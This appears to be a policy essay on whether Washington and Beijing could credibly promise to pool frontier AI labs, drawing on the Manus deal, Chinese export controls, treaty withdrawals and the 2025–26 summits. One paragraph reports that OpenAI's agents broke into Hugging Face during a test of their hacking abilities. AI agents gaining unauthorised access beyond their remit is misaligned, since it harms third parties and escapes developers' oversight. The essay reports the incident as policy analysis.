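In 2026 Chinese agencies began requiring leading AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The government had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. It now applies them to people at private AI firms based on their importance to the country rather than their rank. In September it told some executives that their spouses and children would need permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many people the rules cover.

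Travel controls would remove much of the risk that Chinese researchers would leave a joint lab for a foreign competitor. They would also let Beijing decide which researchers could work at a site abroad and when they had to come home. But the controls cannot make anyone do good research, and The Straits Times notes that they may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers.

#### The Manus case

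Butterfly Effect, which makes the AI agent Manus, started in Beijing in 2022. In mid-2025 it laid off dozens of staff in China and moved its core team to Singapore. Many Chinese start-ups had made similar moves to get closer to foreign investors and customers and to be less subject to Beijing's control. Meta bought Butterfly Effect in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion.

It didn't work for Manus. The commerce ministry announced a review on January 8, 2026, and in March the authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Meta had completed the deal four months earlier, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The order relied on 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment, and Butterfly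 Effect still had a registered company in China, according to Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026).

Gordon (2026) wrote in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it was unclear how Meta could unwind the acquisition. On August 11, more than seven months after the purchase, Manus said that it would soon be independent again and that some data users had generated since the sale would have to be deleted, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Deleting data would not remove anything Meta's engineers had learned from Manus's staff.

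The case is strong evidence that Beijing can stop a transfer of technology, even one that has already happened on paper. Two of the founders were in China, which gave Beijing leverage that no court order would give an American president over a lab's researchers. But the government stepped in only after Manus had sold itself to an American company, so Beijing does not always know about its start-ups' plans, or act on them.

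#### Controls on exporting models

On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the rest. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that, as of November 20, the new list was still a draft, but exporters already had to register transfers of the technologies on it.

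The proposal would require a licence to export the weights and source code of the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would qualify in any of three ways:

- if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- if it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts
- if it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage

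By October, the largest Chinese training runs had reached roughly a fifth of the first threshold, so the other two would matter more initially. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on what regulators class as "important data".

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by October 22, less than a week after the announcement, according to a state-linked account that *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The firms may also have had their own reasons,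 since a company can earn more from a model that customers can't download, and American labs had been restricting similar abilities for months.

A joint project would need licences under these rules. Running a covered model on servers in another country would count as exporting it, though the government has suggested that licences could be automatic when the Chinese provider owns the servers. The licence requirement would be an easy hurdle, like Jimmy Carter's oil price controls, because the ministry that issues licences answers to the leaders who signed the deal.

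#### Stopping a lab and making it contribute

In each of these cases, Beijing stopped something. Washington can do that too, as its June order to Anthropic showed. Making an unwilling firm hand over its best work would be a harder test of a government's power.

Beijing has some record of exerting control over private technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant, the finance company that Alibaba's founder Jack Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. In 2021 a state investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. No American president could force Anthropic's founders to give up control this way without paying them, and a founder who resisted would have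 a good chance in court.

There is still no public case of Beijing making a leading lab give its best unreleased model to a foreign partner. Ma surrendered votes, which a government can count, but officials might not notice if a lab's managers handed over an older version of a model or left out details of how they trained it. In September the cyberspace regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA relays. The account is second-hand, and the companies may have done nothing wrong. But if the regulator had to investigate such a basic question, it did not have a complete view of what the labs were doing.

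On balance, Beijing is better able than Washington to keep a promise to contribute its labs. This advantage is largest when owners or staff openly refuse, and smaller when they quietly contribute less than they could.

### Weights that are already public

Beijing has much less control over models that its labs have already released. Most leading Chinese developers have published the weights of at least some of their best models. Webster explains that people can use these models for any purpose. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. An order from Beijing would not remove the copies those hackers hold.

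The draft export rules exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. A pooling negotiation could also lead Chinese labs to release models early if they expected the deal to forbid later releases. Unlike a slow Senate vote, a rushed release would permanently reduce what the two governments could pool.

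Open weights also change what China has to offer. American labs can already download Kimi K3, Moonshot's large model, so Beijing can't ask for much in return for it. Beijing could still contribute chips, researchers, unreleased models, and the training data and code that most Chinese labs keep private. But it could not promise the joint project exclusive use of a model that thousands of people had already copied. If the deal were a limit on dangerous capabilities, American negotiators would have to consider what those copies could do, because they would still pose a risk even if Beijing kept its promise.

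### Whether a ratified promise lasts longer

Democracies might make up for their slowness in reaching agreements by keeping them more reliably. Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more credible. A parliament that helps make an agreement reveals early what it will accept, and is less likely to obstruct the agreement later. Her evidence includes the European Union, where countries whose parliaments were closely involved in negotiations, such as Denmark, tended to do better at putting EU rules into national law.

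In the earlier example, where Beijing contributes 70 for a deal worth 100 if Washington delivers, Beijing might prefer a promise that takes longer to make. If the president could sign an executive agreement tomorrow, but it had only a 60% chance of delivery, Beijing would expect to lose 10. Now suppose a treaty has a 50% chance of passing the Senate and, if it passes, a 90% chance of delivery. Beijing would expect to gain 20 if the treaty passes and would lose nothing if the Senate rejects it, because it would not yet have contributed. Its average gain is 10, even though the treaty is more likely than the executive agreement to end without delivery.

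Studies of alliances offer some support. Kurt Gaubatz, in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), found that since the early nineteenth century, alliances between democracies had lasted longer than other alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), found that autocracies were more likely to break alliances when a new leader depended on different supporters from the last one, but that such changes had no clear effect on democracies. That matters for China because Xi is 73 and a joint AI project might have to outlast him.

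These findings fit a US–China deal poorly, since Gaubatz's result is about pairs of democracies. In a study of cooperation between pairs of countries from 1953 to 1978, Leeds (1999) found that a democracy and an autocracy, the pairing Washington and Beijing would form, cooperated less readily than two democracies or two autocracies did. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) dispute the general claim that democracies are more reliable allies. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, they found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid in war, which they blame on the regular turnover of leaders and majorities. Alliances are also an imperfect guide to pooling, since a country can belong to one for decades without ever having to give up much.

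#### American withdrawals

Washington's own record would give Beijing better evidence that American promises may not last. In 2015 Barack Obama agreed with Iran and five other powers, including China, to ease sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. He never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

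The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice. Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. A joint lab would struggle to survive that pattern, because researchers and governments would have little reason to move their best work into a project that might lose its largest member every four years.

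The Senate had approved neither agreement, which gives Martin's argument some support, but presidents have also left treaties that the Senate had approved. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. China once benefited from this freedom. When Carter recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, he also gave notice that he would end America's defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955. Several members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

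A Senate vote therefore protects an agreement more from the Senate itself than from a later president. It shows that enough politicians supported the deal at the time, which makes the first few years safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each presidential election carries a 25% chance of producing a president who would leave. The project would then have a 75% chance of surviving one election and about a 42% chance of surviving three. If ratification halved the risk at each election, the chance of surviving three would rise to about 67%. Even a modest risk at each election adds up quickly over a long project.

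#### China's record

Beijing has no elections of this kind, so its policy can be steadier while one leader remains in charge. But nobody in China could stop Xi from leaving a deal. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) notes that critics accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling, in areas from military communication to arms control. She concedes that this may be true but still favours talks.

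Hong Kong is the case Western governments cite most. In a 1984 declaration with Britain, China promised that the city would keep its way of life for 50 years after its return in 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document without practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a security law on the city. Britain considers the law a breach of the declaration, which China denies. If Britain is right, the breach was a voluntary defection, since nobody in China had prevented the government from keeping its promise.

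In a January 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist then at the Peterson Institute, calculated that it bought only about 57% of the total it had committed to and none of the extra $200 billion. The shortfall is hard to interpret because the pandemic reduced demand and Boeing had trouble delivering aircraft, but it is still a reason not to assume that Beijing can always get its orders carried out. Producing good research in a joint lab would also be harder than buying more soybeans.

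Some unratified promises have lasted. China has held no acknowledged nuclear test since 1996, although neither it nor the United States has ratified the test ban. Each has had reasons not to restart large tests, including the likelihood that the other would follow. A pooling deal might last in the same way if each government kept gaining more from the project than it could by leaving. That would be hard to maintain, because the project's models might become good enough for one side to take a copy and continue alone.

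### What each side has most reason to fear

At the start, Beijing should worry most that Washington will try to keep its promises and fail. If Congress, the courts and the labs let the project through, the greater danger would be a later president who could keep the agreement but chose not to, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. Chinese negotiators would therefore need protection against involuntary defection in the first years and voluntary defection after any American election.

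American negotiators have more reason to fear voluntary than involuntary defection throughout. The controls that let Beijing deliver researchers and models would also let it call the researchers home, refuse an export licence or secretly tell a lab to keep its best model out of the project. An American researcher who knew about a hidden model could resign, speak to a journalist and find another job, but a Chinese researcher whose family needs permission to travel would take a much greater risk by speaking out. Beijing could also fail involuntarily if a Chinese company deceived it or someone misused weights that were already public. But a Chinese leader would have trouble persuading Washington that a private lab had defied him, even if it were true.

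## Domestic politics in the US–China AI talks of 2025 and 2026

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three summits since May 2026, and the results allow a limited test of these ideas. If an American president has trouble delivering what he doesn't control, we would expect the two governments to agree only to things their executives could do without a new American law and without taking anything from a private company. The results roughly fit that prediction. But they might also fit it if Trump never wanted a larger deal, so the test needs evidence that separates the two explanations.

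### What the two governments agreed

The summits began with a trade deal that didn't cover AI. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. A month earlier, the US Commerce Department had extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on certain blacklists, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. On October 9, China had announced broad new controls on rare earths. Each government agreed to suspend its new controls, the American ones for a year from November 10, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Both governments had imposed the controls by administrative order, so neither needed a legislature to suspend them.

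Trump also cut the tariffs he had imposed over fentanyl by ten percentage points. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs removed a threat he had been using to bargain, though he could still keep his promise to Beijing.

By China's account, AI became part of the talks at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. The last official AI dialogue had taken place two years earlier, under Joe Biden (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

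When Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, both governments announced an AI agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese text also puts the next exchange "in" November, and the American one "by" November.

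The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go further than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Global Times (2026), a Communist Party newspaper, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If Bessent is right, this is the most specific AI commitment of the year, but his account may be an American reading of a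 vague conversation.

#### Who had to consent

| Commitment | Who had to consent | Who has to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend new export controls (Busan) | The two executives | Commerce Department and Chinese ministries |
| Buy American crops and 200 Boeing aircraft (Busan and Beijing) | The two executives, buyers and sellers | Chinese buyers, American farmers and Boeing |
| Hold an AI dialogue (Beijing and Washington) | The two executives | Officials |
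| Open a channel for AI incidents (Washington) | The two executives | Officials, with information from labs |
| Cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way (Washington) | The two executives, unless the US cuts go below rates set by Congress | Customs agencies |
| Conclude a memorandum on military crises (Washington) | The two executives | The two militaries |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, by Bessent's account) | The two executives | The two militaries |

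None of the AI commitments needed a new American law, and none required a lab to give up its weights, chips or staff. The trade deals did involve private property, such as Boeing's aircraft and farmers' soybeans, but the owners want to sell it. A more accurate version of the hypothesis is that the two governments agreed to nothing that would force an American company to act against its will.

The incident channel comes closest to an exception. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.

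The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows why the White House would depend on the labs for timely warnings. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform between July 11 and July 13, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, a hotline between the two governments would have been of little use that week, because the White House would not have known what to report. A California law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but it usually gives them 15 days. The president can promise a hotline without anyone's approval, but he can't promise that it will carry timely warnings unless the labs cooperate or Congress requires them to.

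### The White House accord

On September 29, four days after the Washington summit ended, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

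Before the summit, the Trump administration had floated a plan to ask labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The accord, which is not an agreement with China, gave Trump something like the American half of that plan.

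Around the start of September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that Washington first prove its rules were "equally effective against its own companies". The post singled out Anthropic and suggested an investigation and third-party audits. Many observers took it as a statement of Beijing's conditions for the talks. It is the nearest thing in the public record to a Chinese demand for evidence that Washington could deliver on its promises, although, because it attacked an American company, it may have been meant mainly as propaganda.

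The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already mostly met this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The accord's auditors might help too. But all of these measures concern the supervision of companies inside the United States, so Beijing could not learn from them whether a president could make a lab carry out a promise to China.

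The accord is some evidence of what the labs will consent to, because it needed their agreement. Six companies quickly signed it, and it has no penalties and leaves every asset with its owner. They might have accepted stronger terms, but nobody has published evidence that Trump asked for any. If he cited the accord to reassure Beijing, he would be offering promises that the companies could legally drop.

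### Chip controls as something to trade

A US president can bargain with export controls more easily than with almost anything else in AI policy, because he can tighten or loosen them by order. Trump did so at Busan, and he later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, among others, access to computing power above a set limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which are now several years old. The rule also requires licences for shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,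 Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers already renting out more than the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The administration was divided over the rule. The Commerce Department described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual phrase for a Commerce announcement. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of a split between agencies. Bessent had said the week before that he was frustrated by delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, according to an Associated Press report summarised in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

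As the Schelling conjecture suggests, a president could use a quarrel like this by telling Beijing that his Treasury secretary wanted tougher controls and would get them unless China offered something in return. No public account describes Trump doing this. When reporters asked him about the divisions on November 16, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He was attributing the restraint to concern for Beijing's feelings, and signaling to Beijing that the timing of controls was up to him. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down the dispute and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

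If Trump released the rule to gain leverage, there is no sign that it worked. Both relevant Chinese ministries objected. HeadTopics reports that chips appeared neither in Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor in China's readout of the meeting. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy.

The rule also shows that it can be hard to tell when a president needs Congress. The Commerce Department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rented computing, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. WilmerHale notes that the department had also told companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. The department then issued the rule without the new law, and it now claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*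 (2026) explains. A president who reads old statutes this broadly could promise more without Congress than the law seems to allow, but Beijing would have to consider whether the promise would survive a lawsuit or the next president.

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would bind Trump more firmly by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If it passed without a power to waive it, Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he was unable to lift those restrictions. No published account of the summits reports that he cited the bill.

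### Looking for pressure at home

Before the September summit, members of both parties pressed Trump to confront Xi over reports that China had given Iran intelligence for attacks on American troops, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Trump confirmed afterwards that he and Xi had discussed Iran. The pressure may have helped put Iran on the agenda, but their discussion does not show that Trump told Xi Congress would reject a deal without concessions on Iran.

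American companies did affect the administration's policy on Chinese AI. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but had not done so by September, after strong opposition from domestic technology firms. The opposition left Washington with one less possible concession to offer China, since it couldn't lift restrictions it had never imposed. In this case, domestic constraints weakened an American threat without affecting any American promise.

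The Republican losses in November's midterms could have strengthened or weakened Trump's bargaining position in the talks. A president facing a hostile Congress might say he could now accept fewer of Beijing's terms. But he might also be more eager for a success abroad and so accept a worse deal. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan takes the second view, saying Trump "desperately needed a win" after the election, according to HeadTopics.

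Trump's requests fit that view slightly better. He said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that a farm deal could help Trump after his party's losses in agricultural states. But he had already won promises of soybean purchases at Busan, a year before the midterms, so the losses may have had nothing to do with the request. Either way, he was asking for something that would benefit his voters, not claiming that they prevented him from making a concession. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar, told Global Times that the losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Global Times is a Party newspaper and has reasons to stress continuity, but nothing that happened in Shenzhen contradicts Wu.

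Ng reports that Trump also told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This is close to the opposite of Schelling's tactic, because a leader who presents himself as free to decide loses his excuse for refusing. The remark also reminds Beijing that an understanding with Trump may not outlast him.

Washington's hard-liners might give Trump some bargaining advantage with Beijing even if he never mentions them. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks China still sees Trump as a check on tougher voices in Washington, HeadTopics reports. If so, Chinese leaders have reason to help him succeed so they can avoid dealing with those voices. That would be a mild version of the advantage the Schelling conjecture describes, but nobody can yet point to a concession that resulted from it.

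No published account describes Xi refusing a term by citing public opinion or opposition within the Party either. That fits the earlier argument that such claims are hard for him to make credibly. But the lack of such accounts on both sides is weak evidence, since leaders are more likely to use these arguments in private. Most of what we know about Sato's textile promise comes from records that governments released decades later.

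The next chance to use them is the G20 summit at Trump's resort in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were left for that meeting. The truce now runs until January 10, 2027, a week after the new Congress takes office. Trump could tell Xi that the Democrats who will control it will demand more, and Xi could reply that he would rather wait to see what they do. Before the summit, Bessent said only that he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

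### Distrust, the American lead and Trump's own views

The talks' modest results can be explained without supposing that either government was unable to deliver what it promised. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after the September summit he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he had earlier dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese state media made the reverse accusation, that American warnings were fearmongering meant to keep the United States ahead.

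Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who would accept modest limits on American AI, also attributes the results to the race itself. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. At a panel that VOA covered, he said the September results may therefore be close to the most that the relationship allows. Bessent's own reason for rejecting a pause was that "the Chinese won't pause", not that Congress or the labs would never accept one.

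Chip policy gives the best evidence for this explanation. Trump can loosen export controls without a vote in Congress, and Nvidia would be glad to sell more to China. If deliverability were the main obstacle, we would expect the largest American concessions on chips. Instead, Bessent says Trump took a "very firm line" on them in November. In an interview that week, Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips only in two or three years, when they would no longer be the best. He withheld a concession he could have delivered, so his own preferences seem to have limited what he offered.

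But Trump's dislike of global rules can't be the whole explanation. The Biden administration was much more favourable to international cooperation on AI, yet its dialogue with China in May 2024 also produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both presidents faced distrust and competition between the two countries. The labs were also privately owned under both, so the comparison can't rule out that a president would struggle to deliver on promises that depend on them. However, neither president is known to have offered China anything large enough for that problem to arise.

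To show that Washington's limited ability to deliver on its promises was the obstacle, we would need a case in which it offered something that depended on the labs and Beijing refused because it doubted they would cooperate. There is no public record of such an offer. The incident channel could produce a small one if the two governments try to agree on how soon an American company's accident must be reported to Beijing, because the White House would be promising information that only the company can supply.

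## Ways to make a promise about private labs deliverable

A deadline for reporting AI accidents to Beijing would be a modest promise, and a president could secure it at home before offering it. Congress could require labs to report serious incidents within hours, or the labs could agree to do so by contract. Similar methods might work for pooling. But most of these methods make it harder for the president to tell Beijing that people at home won't let him concede more.

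### Authority from Congress before the talks

American trade negotiators have worked this way for about fifty years. After the failure over the American Selling Price, Congress created a procedure in the Trade Act of 1974, later called trade promotion authority. Congress sets out its objectives in advance and agrees to vote on the finished deal within a fixed period. The president submits a single bill containing every change in American law that the deal needs. Members can't amend the bill, it needs only a simple majority in each house, and a limit on debate prevents a filibuster.

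The procedure worked well for the Tokyo Round of trade talks. In 1979 the House approved the results by 395 votes to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4. The bill abolished the American Selling Price, which Congress had refused to do after the Kennedy Round. Putnam notes that the 1974 law also set up committees for industries to advise the negotiators, and that this exposed interest groups directly to the consequences of their demands. A similar committee for AI could tell the president which terms the labs and cloud companies would resist.

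For a pooling deal, one bill could approve the agreement, fund it and give the president power over training. In the earlier example, delivery required Congress to appropriate the money, the deal to survive a lawsuit and the staff not to walk out. Each had a 90% chance, so the chance of delivery was about 73%. If Congress approved the money along with the deal, before Beijing contributed anything, the chance of delivery after signing would rise to 81%.

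The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the risk of leaving the domestic law until after a treaty is ratified. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the convention as a precedent for restricting private industry under a treaty. The Senate approved it in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998. The companies' declarations about their chemicals reached the international inspectors in 2000, about three years late. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The delay might have been longer if the chemical industry had opposed the treaty instead of supporting it.

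Trade promotion authority doesn't guarantee a vote, because either house can change its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia two days after George W. Bush submitted it, and Congress didn't approve the agreement until 2011. Barack Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016 while he had this authority, but he never submitted it to Congress, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. The authority expired in 2021.

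The procedure could also weaken the president's bargaining position. Suppose two-thirds of senators would insist on at least 60% of the votes in a joint project for the United States, but a simple majority of both houses would accept 50%. With no floor, the two sides in the 100-point example would settle on 55. A floor of 60 would raise that to 60, but a floor of 50 would leave it unchanged, so the United States would get five points less under the easier vote. Congress could prevent this by allowing the fast vote only for deals that give the United States at least 60%. Putnam also warns that preparing people at home for a compromise makes it harder for a negotiator to look immovable abroad.

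### Contracts with the labs

A government can ask the labs for their consent before it signs a treaty with Beijing. It might pay each lab for an option to license a model on agreed terms if the treaty took effect within two years. An option would be firmer than an executive's assurance, because a court can order a company to hand over something unique that it has agreed to sell. The contract would also give the labs some protection. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a new law broke its contracts with savings banks.

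Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks companies would join willingly if they could still profit from frontier AI, and that their willingness would reduce the risk of long lawsuits. Existing arrangements offer some support for this, though they require much less of the labs. According to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their advanced models. A June 2026 executive order encouraged developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Labs keep their models under these arrangements, so they don't show what a lab would charge for a copy.

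If the project needed every leading lab, the last one to sign could demand an enormous price. The contracts could instead take effect once, say, four of five labs had signed. That would weaken each lab's power to block the deal, but Beijing would have to accept that one American lab might stay outside the project.

Contracts also reveal the least that a lab will accept. If a contract allowed the project to go ahead with a 50% American vote share, the president could no longer claim that the founders would refuse 55%. A company also can't sign away its researchers' right to resign, so a contract would do more to secure a finished model than to secure the next one.

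### Paying those who could block the deal

Compensation is easier to judge by how much it improves the chance of delivery than by whether the recipient deserves it. Putnam similarly argues that a modest benefit for an undecided voter does more for ratification than a large one for someone who already supports the deal. When Jimmy Carter needed votes for the Panama Canal treaties, his White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects.

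In the earlier example, raising the chance of delivery from 60% to 90% increased the two countries' total gain from 36 to 54. An even split would give the United States 9 of the extra 18 points. It could therefore use up to 9 points to win over the people blocking delivery without ending up worse off, or more if Beijing contributed.

It could make sense to offer extra money to staff rather than shareholders. In a hypothetical case, paying 500 key researchers $10 million a year each to stay would cost $5 billion annually. Adding the same amount to a purchase price of $1.1 trillion would give Anthropic's shareholders less than half a per cent more. If the owners had already agreed to sell, the money would probably be better spent on the researchers. It would do little to persuade a founder who thought the project dangerous, and changing the safety terms might work better.

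A foreign party can also deal directly with the people who might block an agreement. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) faced Italian unions and left-wing parties that opposed its demand for austerity. By Putnam's account, the IMF's negotiator consulted them and reworked the proposal to reduce the risk that Italy would fail to carry it out. Chinese officials would find it much harder to do this with American labs, because Congress might treat any lab they won over as a security risk.

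If Beijing expected Washington to buy off the labs, it would have less reason to improve its offer, and the labs' resistance would give Washington less leverage. Payments would also give other companies a reason to threaten to withdraw in the hope of being paid to stay.

### Comsat and Intelsat

The United States once entered an international technology project through a private company that Congress created for the purpose. In 1962 AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, put its Telstar satellite into orbit. Some senators wanted public ownership and feared that AT&T would control the new satellite industry. They held up President Kennedy's bill to create the company until the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end debate. Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act that August.

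The Act provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). It was a private company, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and public shareholders elected the other six. Comsat had to tell the State Department about its business negotiations with foreign organisations and take advice on foreign policy. In 1964 it raised $200 million by selling half its shares to communications companies and half to the public. AT&T bought about 29% of the total.

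Comsat then represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium that began in August 1964. Governments signed one agreement, and the organisations they had chosen to invest and operate signed another. Most countries chose a public telecommunications authority, but the United States chose Comsat. The company therefore accepted its obligations directly, and the president didn't have to promise that it would cooperate later. He concluded the agreement between governments as an executive agreement, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

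Comsat started with 61% of the investment and votes, and its share could not fall below 50.6% as other countries joined. It also managed the system. But it could not make important decisions without support from other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965.

The partners accepted American control in 1964 only on explicitly temporary terms, and they disliked having Comsat as both the largest investor and the manager. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. Comsat handed management to an international staff by the end of the 1970s. The United States probably got its favourable early terms more because of its rockets and satellites than because of any constraint at home. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

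#### Why a new firm is easier than an old one

Nobody had to surrender an established satellite business to Comsat. Its investors bought shares in a company whose international purpose was already set by law, and its employees took their jobs knowing that purpose. AT&T didn't get control of the satellite industry, but it kept its telephone business and became a large shareholder in Comsat.

A president who absorbed Anthropic or OpenAI would instead be changing the purpose of a company that already had owners, customers and staff. The owners could demand compensation, and the staff could leave, as staff might after any takeover.

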